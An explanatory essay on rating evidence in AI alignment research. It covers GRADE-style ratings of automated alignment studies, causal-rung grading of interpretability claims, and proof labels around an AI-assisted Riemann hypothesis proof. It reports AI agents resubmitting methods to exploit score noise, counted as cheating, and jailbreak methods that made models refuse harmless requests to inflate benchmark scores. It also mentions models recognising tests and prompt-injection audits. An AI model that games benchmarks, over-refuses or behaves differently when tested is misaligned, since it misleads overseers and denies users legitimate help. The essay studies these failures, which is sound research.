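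Selective reporting is more tempting when experiments are easy to repeat, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. If 150 methods are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 5 points too high on average. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 attempts at cheating that the researchers confirmed among 1,601 methods.

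### A heart drug that improved the wrong number

Even a large, unbiased experiment can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. In medicine, a *surrogate outcome* is an easily measured substitute for an outcome patients care about.

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats, which can develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, the researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. This made the trial a favourable test of suppression as a surrogate for survival.

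NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 treated patients (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, mention that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can itself set off a dangerous rhythm and may explain the extra deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should stop using treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

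*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then erred in the other direction by applying the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Similarly, a method that fails on one small model might still work on others.

Chen and colleagues found a bad surrogate in their own experiments. They had agents train a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and scored each team of agents on a single benchmark. A model can do well on such a benchmark by refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score, while acceptable methods closed 29%. In the worst cases, the model answered 6% of harmless requests. The researchers noticed this because they also measured how the model responded to harmless requests,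 but a method that taught the model to recognise tests would have been harder to notice.

Guyatt lowers the rating more when a surrogate is a weaker predictor of the outcome that matters. In patients with kidney failure, blood calcium and phosphate are such indirect signs of future fractures that the rating drops by two levels. Bone density is a better predictor, so the rating may drop by only one. Alignment benchmarks have no comparable record of predicting harm in real use, so a reviewer could justify lowering the rating by two levels.

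### Ten failures in small models

Chen and colleagues' study is a good test of the whole procedure because it is unusually thorough and the researchers report many of its weaknesses. For each failure, they chose the open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that had the most room to improve. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods and trained the model. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

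The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the worst response from 1 (safe) to 10. The average score fell from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception and from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing.

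Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential, because a single benchmark was a poor surrogate even for other benchmarks. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two others it closed 2% and −12%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

Several benchmarks together predicted the audit better, but still imperfectly. Chen and colleagues audited four deception methods from different places in the ranking. The lowest-ranked slightly improved the benchmark scores but made the audit score worse than no training did (8.1 against 7.5). A method near the middle did about as well as the winner. Four methods are too few to show that further benchmark gains are worthless, as the researchers point out, but they show that a small gain can be misleading.

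The study's findings on side effects are also imprecise. Anthropic's summary states that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". In the full paper, instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers accepted the methods because no single drop was statistically clear, but they explain that their check would miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If the changes were just noise, all ten would be drops only about once in 1,000 times. Some of the ten share a baseline measurement, so the real odds are less extreme, but the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

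"Moderate" seems a fair rating for the evidence on the narrow question of whether these methods reduce the measured failures in small models. The experiments start at "high" and lose a level because the same team ran and scored them and selected the best of many attempts. In GRADE's wording, the methods "likely" reduce the failures.

### What the results support for frontier models

The rating changes when the question is whether the same methods would reduce harm from the next frontier model. Reviewers might reasonably go through the steps like this:

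| Step | Main consideration | Rating so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Treated and untreated copies of the same model | High |
| Risk of bias | Best of many attempts, AI judges, no outside replication | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | The methods improved an unseen benchmark for all ten failures | Moderate |
| Indirectness | Small models, brief training, and scores in place of real harm | Very low |
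| Imprecision | Many of the effects are large | Very low |
| Publication bias | The researchers logged all 1,601 methods | Very low |

Indirectness decides the result. A reviewer who forgave the possible bias would arrive at "low", which is hardly more encouraging.

Lowering the rating by two levels is defensible, even though doctors routinely apply results from one group of patients to another. Guyatt advises reviewers not to lower the rating for most differences in age or other illnesses, but only because experience shows that such differences rarely change a treatment's relative effect. Alignment researchers have no such experience to rely on, and at least one result suggests the opposite.

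In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. On small open models, their best method recovered 97% of the difference between the weak teacher and the best performance the stronger model could reach. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The company suggests the trial may have been too simple, since it tested one idea with a basic scoring method. The method could still work on large models, but this result makes it hard to assume that success on small ones will carry over.

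Chen and colleagues also have some evidence from a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures in this model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

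This is more direct evidence about the population, and it compares the new method with a serious alternative. But the agent searched for a new solution instead of reusing those from the small models, so the result supports the search process more than any particular method. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts on the same kind of audit the agent was trying to improve. The "weaker" model was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 on a general capability index, compared with 158 for the model it trained.

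Results from older AI models may not hold for new ones, and doctors faced a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Guyatt recounts that laboratory tests later showed the antibodies binding much less well to new variants of the virus. The panel decided that the old trials had become very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs, without waiting for new trials. Alignment researchers could use quick checks similarly. If a method depends on a particular pattern inside the network, for example, they could look for that pattern in each new model before they trust the old results.

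Even a study rated "very low" would give a company good reason to try the methods it tested on the company's next model before trying untested ideas. But having used those methods would not be a good reason to give the model more freedom.

### Would nearly everything rate low?

If relying on benchmark scores lowers a rating by two levels, no method that researchers have tested only on benchmarks can rate above "low", and any other fault lowers it to "very low". Most alignment research would end up with one of those two labels. If nine results in ten were "very low" and the rest "low", two results picked at random would have the same label 82% of the time, so a funder could learn very little from the labels.

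Navaie's small survey suggests that individual criteria might not help anyone choose among papers either. All ten papers in the survey failed on independent verification, and nine of the ten passed on discussing their limitations.

Defenders of GRADE can reply that the written reasons for lowering a rating are as useful as the label, because each one suggests a different experiment:

| Reason for a low rating | A useful next step |
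|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Have an outside team rebuild the method and choose its own tests |
| Imprecision | Train more models before adding more prompts |
| Indirect population | Repeat the experiment on the most capable model available |
| Indirect outcome | Check whether models with better scores cause fewer incidents in use |
| Publication bias | Register experiments before running them |

Two methods can both be rated "very low" even when one needs five more training runs and the other needs a test on a larger model. This reply is convincing, but it is a better argument for the list of reasons than for the four labels, because a funder could use the list and ignore the label.

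The labels become more useful when reviewers also rate narrower claims. The methods from Chen and colleagues' main experiment would get "moderate" for the claim that they reduce measured failures in small models, while the prompt-injection method that worked on only one benchmark would get a much lower rating. All of these methods would get "very low" for the same claim about the next frontier model.

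Even a "very low" rating can be better than none. Guyatt warns that panels sometimes report that no evidence exists when they mean that nobody has studied exactly the right patients. One study of recommendations labelled "expert opinion" found that most relied on indirect evidence. Similarly, a rating with reasons would show outsiders what indirect evidence an AI developer used to judge a new model.

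Clinical ratings depend on reviewers finding the reasons to lower a rating, which may become harder as AI agents do more of the research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions, and the scores the agents were improving often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. A reviewer who missed such a fault would not lower the rating for it.

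## What happened when interpretability claims were graded by causal evidence?

Clinical ratings suit experiments that compare a treated model with an untreated one. Interpretability researchers often claim instead that some part of a network does a particular job, such as recognising a harmful request. They study a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the wording of such claims to the strength of the causal evidence, and reports a pilot study of 50 papers.

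### Three causal rungs

The grades come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Evidence from one rung cannot by itself support a claim on the rung above.

| Rung | Question | Typical method | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does this activity go along with refusals? | Probing | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" |
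| 2. Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Activation patching | "Changing this activity changes refusals on the prompts tested" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this very prompt if the activity had been different? | Necessity tests | "Without this activity, the model would not have refused this prompt" |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. If a probe on layer 12 can tell whether a sentence is positive or negative with 92% accuracy, then that information can be extracted from the layer, but the model may never use it.

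In activation patching, researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally continues with "Paris". If researchers insert the layer-5 activity from "The Colosseum is in" and the answer changes to "Rome", that activity can affect the answer. Researchers repeat this over many prompts to measure an average effect, which is rung 2 evidence.

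Patching can't show that the model needed a component, because another component might have done the same job. Testing necessity means finding out whether the model would have answered a particular prompt differently without the component. Joshi and colleagues argue that this also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed when the component changes. They think most "counterfactual" claims in the field are really rung 2 (interventional) claims.

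In symbols, let *h* be the activity, *y* the model's output and *x*₀ one particular prompt. The three claims are then:

- Association: p(*y* | *h*) ≠ p(*y*)
- Intervention: p(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) ≠ p(*y*)
- Counterfactual: *y* with *h* changed to *h*′, on *x*₀ ≠ *y* as it was, on *x*₀

The "do" means that the researchers set the activity themselves instead of waiting for it to occur.

### From "decodes" to "encodes"

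The 50 papers date from 2021 to 2026 and cover the field's main methods, but they aren't a random sample. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, copied out its claims (186 in all) and gave each claim two grades, following a written codebook. One grade was the rung that the method could reach. The other was the rung that the wording implied, which depended mostly on the verb. "Correlates with" counted as rung 1, "mediates" as rung 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "THE circuit" as rung 3. The study then calculated

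gap = max(0, wording rung − method rung)

so a paper that claimed less than it could have done got a zero.

The probe for positive and negative sentences, for example, is a rung 1 method. If the paper concludes that sentiment "is decodable from layer 12", the wording is also on rung 1 and there is no gap. If it concludes that the model "encodes" sentiment in layer 12, the wording is on rung 3 and the gap is two rungs.

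Joshi and colleagues give an example where the choice of verb matters. Probes can identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with more than 97% accuracy, and people often conclude that BERT represents parts of speech. Later researchers found that similar probes could also learn arbitrary labels with no linguistic meaning. Others removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, and BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

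The evidence a developer needs depends on what they want to do. A reliable probe might be enough for a monitor that only has to flag lies, but a developer who wants to stop a model from lying has to find activity that the model actually uses.

### About half the claims had a gap

One claim had no empirical method behind it, which left 185:

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
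| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

Joshi and colleagues found a gap in 53.5% of the claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. They calculated the interval by resampling whole papers, because claims from the same paper tend to be alike.

Most one-rung gaps came from patching experiments that authors described with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". None of the claims were based on a rung 3 method, so any claim with rung 3 wording had a gap. Only 36 claims were based on rung 1 methods, and 23 of those used rung 3 wording.

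The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the shortness of abstracts doesn't explain the pattern. The type of paper made more difference. On average, 64% of the claims in papers on circuit discovery (finding the set of components behind a behaviour) had a gap, compared with 35% in applied papers. One applied paper, about probes for monitoring a model in production, claimed that probes "may be promising" and had no gap.

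Some of the strong wording is probably habit. An author who writes "the circuit" may mean only the one described in the paper. Excusing the 12 claims whose gap between wording and evidence came entirely from such conventions lowers the rate to 47%.

A more serious problem is that the paper is inconsistent about its key word, "encodes". The codebook puts it on rung 3. Another appendix implies that rung 2 evidence would be enough, because an intervention can show that the model uses the information. The final checklist puts "X encodes Y" on rung 1. Our probe therefore has a gap of two rungs, one or none, depending on which part of the paper the grader follows.

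The phrase "the circuit" has a similar problem. The codebook counts it as a rung 3 claim because it implies that no other circuit performs the task. Elsewhere, Joshi and colleagues explain the problem as a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch of rungs. Calling one of several possible circuits "the circuit" can still overstate the finding, but evidence from a higher rung wouldn't necessarily fix that.

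### Seven models, one codebook

To check the grades, Joshi and colleagues had seven language models from six companies grade all 186 claims again, using the same codebook. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha has the same scale as kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, but it works for any number of raters. The version used here counts a two-rung disagreement as worse than a one-rung disagreement.

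Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance that alpha should be above 0.6. It was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording. All seven models agreed on the method's rung for 70% of the claims and on the wording's rung for 34%.

The models also differed widely in how often they found a gap. DeepSeek V3 found one in 34% of claims and Mistral Large in 66%. The seven rates average 51%, close to the headline figure, but a study using only one model could have reported that either a third or two-thirds of the claims were overstated, depending on the model.

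Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in 41.9% of claims in the rerun, compared with 53.5% when it first graded them. Joshi and colleagues expected a difference because the original grading allowed repeated refinement with human oversight, while the rerun used one fixed prompt. But 41.9% is outside the original confidence interval. That interval accounts for chance in which papers were chosen but not for the choice of grader or procedure, so the real uncertainty is larger.

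Human checking was limited. People checked 43 claims from 12 papers, and 84% of those claims needed no correction. People also reviewed about 25 claims used as examples for the graders, but the study does not report how often the models agreed with these reviewers. Joshi and colleagues warn that the models all learned from the same interpretability literature, so they may agree with one another because they picked up the same habits from it.

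### Wording, evidence and truth

The pilot measured whether a reader could take a claim to mean more than the method supports. It did not test whether the claim was true or the authors intended the stronger meaning. Hedges made little difference to the grades. "May encode" still counted as rung 3, even if the paper explained its limits elsewhere. But only three of the 99 claims with a gap had a note about an explicit hedge.

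The paper behind one widely replicated result described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a network had learned, a claim one or two rungs above what its methods could support. But several groups had confirmed the findings, and the mathematical setting was simple enough to support strong conclusions. *Case Studies*, part of an online framework for judging interpretability claims, gives its top verdict, "validated (within scope)", to a claim of the same kind about how a toy network does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces).

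A claim can also have no gap and very little evidence. If a paper reports that a probe barely beats chance and calls the result a weak correlation, the gap is zero. A funder who ranked papers by their gaps would therefore reward modest wording, even when the evidence is weak.

The method's rung is closer to a grade of evidence, but high-rung methods can fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. It warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained, randomly initialised networks. On rung 3, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that counterfactual tests miss some causes when several are each sufficient. If either of two components can make a model refuse, removing one changes nothing, so researchers who test them one at a time may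 wrongly rule out both.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary audit of a model that spots signs of a heart attack. The auditors reproduce the original patching results, then notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several components that had looked important have little or no effect. The study was on rung 2 despite this flaw, so a rung, like one of RAIL's caps, only limits what a study can support. Other checks have to determine whether the study reaches that limit.

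### The checklist

Joshi and colleagues offer a one-page checklist on which authors write down exactly what they measured, the rung of their method and the rung of their claim. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they can run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording, for example from "implements" to "correlates with".

The remaining items cover some of what a gap doesn't measure. Authors list the explanations they haven't ruled out, such as a probe that responds to a word's length instead of its meaning. They state what they varied to check that the result held, such as the prompts or random seeds. They also say where the claim applies. For example, a finding about English grammar in GPT-2 small shouldn't be extended to other languages or larger models.

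Joshi and colleagues don't want the checklist to discourage exploratory work, and it doesn't require a high rung. The checklist would need a single definition of "encodes" before we could expect two authors to fill it in the same way.

### Other gradings in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the pilot or repeated it with human graders, but other researchers have graded similar claims. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found that none had a section setting out the conditions its causal claims depend on, such as that patching one pathway does not switch on another. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they had seen only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell what the main text left out.

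Lin and Liu's human coders agreed more on the type of claim in the abstract (kappa = 0.56) than on whether the authors had disclosed their assumptions (kappa = 0.26). The coders answered different questions from the pilot's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that replacing AI graders with people wouldn't guarantee agreement.

Others have moved towards rating different kinds of evidence separately. Lan and colleagues built a simple tool that has a language model check a written claim about a circuit against ten criteria. In their toy example, the claim met eight and failed two, both about whether the same circuit would turn up again under slightly different conditions. They caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. *Design Principles*, from the same online framework as *Case Studies*, rejects a single score because two circuits could get the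 same total for different reasons. The framework's case study of the field's most thoroughly analysed circuit rates the causal evidence "causally suggestive". This circuit consists of 26 components that help GPT-2 Small choose the right name in a sentence. It does well on necessity and sufficiency but less well on specificity, meaning whether disabling the circuit harms only the behaviour in question.

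In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so they graded how much each paper depends on the assumption that it does. GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels based on which of their claims would become false if the assumption were wrong. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail.

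That question is a better test than a list of verbs, because an author can write "encodes" out of habit without basing any further claim on it. GPT-4o still applied it unreliably. When a person graded 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, ten that it had placed in the top two levels did not belong there. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have placed about 22 of the 100 in those levels, so nearly half of those placements were wrong. The true share of papers in the top two levels could be well below 21.7%, unless GPT-4o also missed a similar number that belonged there.

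## What do mathematicians' labels guarantee, and could they grade alignment theory?

Interpretability researchers use the word "encodes" whether their evidence is weak or strong. Mathematicians use "theorem" more strictly, and have other labels for statements they haven't proved. Some alignment researchers hope to work the same way, by defining a safety property exactly and proving that a system has it.

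### From conjecture to machine-checked theorem

A *conjecture* is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. Collecting examples doesn't change the label. The function li(*x*) is a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an online fact check, points out that this estimate is never too low for *x* up to 10¹⁹. Yet mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some *x* no larger than about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

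A *heuristic argument* gives a reason to expect that a statement is true, without proving it. Near a large number *n*, roughly one number in ln *n* is prime. If primes were scattered at random with that density, there would be infinitely many pairs that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. But the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs that differ by one, and the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Number theorists correct for known patterns like this one, but they can't be sure they know them all.

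A *conditional theorem* has a complete proof that starts from a named but unproved assumption. If the assumption turns out to be false, the proof is still valid but the result is of little use. A *theorem* without conditions assumes only the accepted axioms, and in practice the label means specialists have read the proof and found no gap. For a *machine-checked theorem*, a computer program has also verified every step.

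### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed

The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … . According to the hypothesis, every zero of the function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how far π(*x*) can differ from li(*x*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

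Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, according to Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, whom plusbeauxjours quotes. Lowell Schoenfeld proved one of them in 1976. If the hypothesis holds, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln(*x*) / 8π

For *x* = 1,000,000, the formula allows an error of about 550, and the estimate is off by 130. The conclusion of Schoenfeld's argument became an unconditional theorem in November 2026, although the argument itself didn't need to change.

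Other results needed a stronger assumption than the Riemann hypothesis. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the *generalised* version makes the same claim about every Dirichlet L-function. Each of these functions multiplies the *n*th term of the zeta function's sum by a weight that depends on the remainder when *n* is divided by a fixed number. Dividing by 4, for example, can give 1 − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + … . The zeta function is the case where every weight is 1, so the generalised hypothesis implies the original one, but not the other way round.

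Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers relied on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The test tries a series of numbers, any of which may prove that *n* is composite. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis holds, every composite *n* has such a number below 2(ln *n*)². About 106,000 trials would then be enough to determine whether a 100-digit *n* is prime.

Alpöge's release also covers this version. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists five theorems in the release, including the claim for all Dirichlet L-functions. Naru News points out that the organisations behind Lean, the proof checker Alpöge used, certified only the Riemann hypothesis. But Sutherland's checks covered all five theorems, as did the checks Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

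The *extended* hypothesis is about Dedekind zeta functions, each of which belongs to a number field, such as the numbers *a* + *b*√2 where *a* and *b* are fractions. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) puts it third on a ladder of generalisations. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) proves it for "totally real" fields, including the one with √2, and for a related family called CM fields. The proof uses three results from the literature, and Lean has checked only the deduction from them. The machine-checked part is therefore conditional on those results, although the theorem itself has no unproved assumptions.

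| Hypothesis | Status at the end of November 2026 | A result that assumed it |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann | Proved and machine-checked | Schoenfeld's limit on the error in counting primes |
| Generalised | Proved and machine-checked | Miller's test always gives the right answer |
| Extended | Proved for totally real and CM fields; deduction machine-checked | Hooley's theorem on repeating decimals, which needs other fields |

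Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem is about Artin's conjecture. One case of the conjecture is that for infinitely many primes *p*, such as 7, the decimal for 1/*p* repeats only after *p* − 1 digits. Hooley assumed the extended Riemann hypothesis for fields that are mostly neither totally real nor CM, so his theorem was still conditional at the end of November. In October, Thorner (2026) had proved a weaker statement for every number field in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*: there are no zeros with a real part above 1 − 1/6000.

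Many authors write "GRH" when they mean the extended version, so anyone who wants to delete "assuming GRH" from an old theorem has to check which functions its proof used.

### Should speculative mathematics carry a label?

Mathematicians have argued about how strictly to apply these labels. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried about results that authors announced with only a sketch of a proof. Physicists were also contributing mathematical predictions without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn valued such work but thought it did damage when authors presented it as finished, because other researchers couldn't tell which parts were reliable and few wanted to fill in a proof if somebody else had already taken the credit.

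As a remedy, Jaffe and Quinn proposed that speculative work use "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". They also wanted a large share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the rigorous proof.

One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston's work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. They complained that he had never fully published his proof and that his claim had become a roadblock for others.

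Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Early in his career he had quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and written them up in the conventional way. Within a few years most other mathematicians had left the subject. Some thought he would soon solve its remaining problems, and his papers did little to help people learn how he thought. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put his effort into lecture notes and teaching, and the subject grew. He concluded that mathematicians should aim to advance human understanding and that proving theorems is only one way to do it.

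Thurston's experience is a good argument against giving credit only for proofs, but it doesn't justify calling a conjecture a theorem. The two sides disagreed more about rewards than about labels. Neither had a procedure for cases where experts disagree about whether a proof is complete.

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted more than 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums such as 5 + 27 = 32. The distinct primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is slightly smaller than 32. Roughly, the conjecture is that the product is rarely much smaller than the largest number. Very few people could follow the proof. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with Mochizuki and concluded that one step had a gap they saw no way to close. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood him.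 In 2021 a journal of which he was chief editor published the proof, though he took no part in the decision. Many number theorists went on calling the statement a conjecture even after the proof was published.

"Claimed" would be a useful label for proofs that are still being checked. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil wrote that a colleague had been examining it for months and that it looked good so far. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who writes as Persiflage did not object to publishing the draft, but thought Vakil's post implied that the society's president endorsed it.

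### What a proof checker checks

Thomas Hales turned to proof checkers after a similar frustration. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees were "99% certain" that it was correct. Hales and a large team then rewrote the proof so that computers could check every step, and finished in 2014.

Lean is a programming language for writing both mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, recommends that readers ask four questions about any such proof, especially if an AI wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for Alpöge's proof:

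| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians mean? | Yes. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people have compiled the 17 million lines |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared them |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Several separately written checkers accepted it |

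Using several checkers protects against faults in any one of them. Lean's kernel had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. Two of the other checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. Sutherland also confirmed that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, an author could declare the conclusion an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

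No program can check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Experts make such slips too. The zeta function is undefined at *s* = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler's first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude *s* = 1 until two colleagues pointed out the danger. The assigned value turned out to be about −0.977. If it had been 0, the formal statement would have been false even if the real hypothesis were true. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the construction behind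 the definition that Alpöge's proof uses.

The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state because Mathlib already contains the definitions. Axiom's AI system formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully.

Code attached to a paper can also fall short of proving its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems come with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A "machine-checked" label should therefore name the exact statement that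 the machine checked.

### Proved but not yet understood

In the past, when a theorem was proved, at least one person understood why it was true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The computer-readable version of the proof is complete. Rubinstein is working on a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. The guide's November draft is still a conditional argument, because it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements that it does not prove.

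Thurston noticed the difference in 1994. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a huge computer calculation in 1976, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the result, but that they also wanted to understand it.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, now check authors' understanding separately from the correctness of their proofs. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI. These rules suggest that a correct proof no longer shows that its author understood the problem.

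Some mathematicians want to change what earns credit. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes academic credit for explanations that show how someone might have thought of an idea. Huiberts's *This is normal bad work* (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists new results by how "digested" they are, starting with one that has both a readable proof and a formal one.

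Understanding why a proof works has a practical use in AI safety. A developer with a machine-checked theorem about one system can be confident only of that theorem. To judge whether a similar theorem would hold for next year's system, someone has to know which features of the first system the proof depends on.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes bringing proofs to AI systems. It argues that testing can't give strong enough assurance for dangerous systems, because testers may miss a failure and a model may recognise that it is being tested. It compares AI with bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too.

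Their approach has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For a warehouse robot, the world model might describe how the robot and nearby people can move, the specification might forbid collisions above a certain speed, and the verifier would look for a proof that no permitted sequence of movements leads to such a collision.

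Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the options for each part on a ladder. The two ladders below are independent, so level 3 on one doesn't correspond to level 3 on the other:

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
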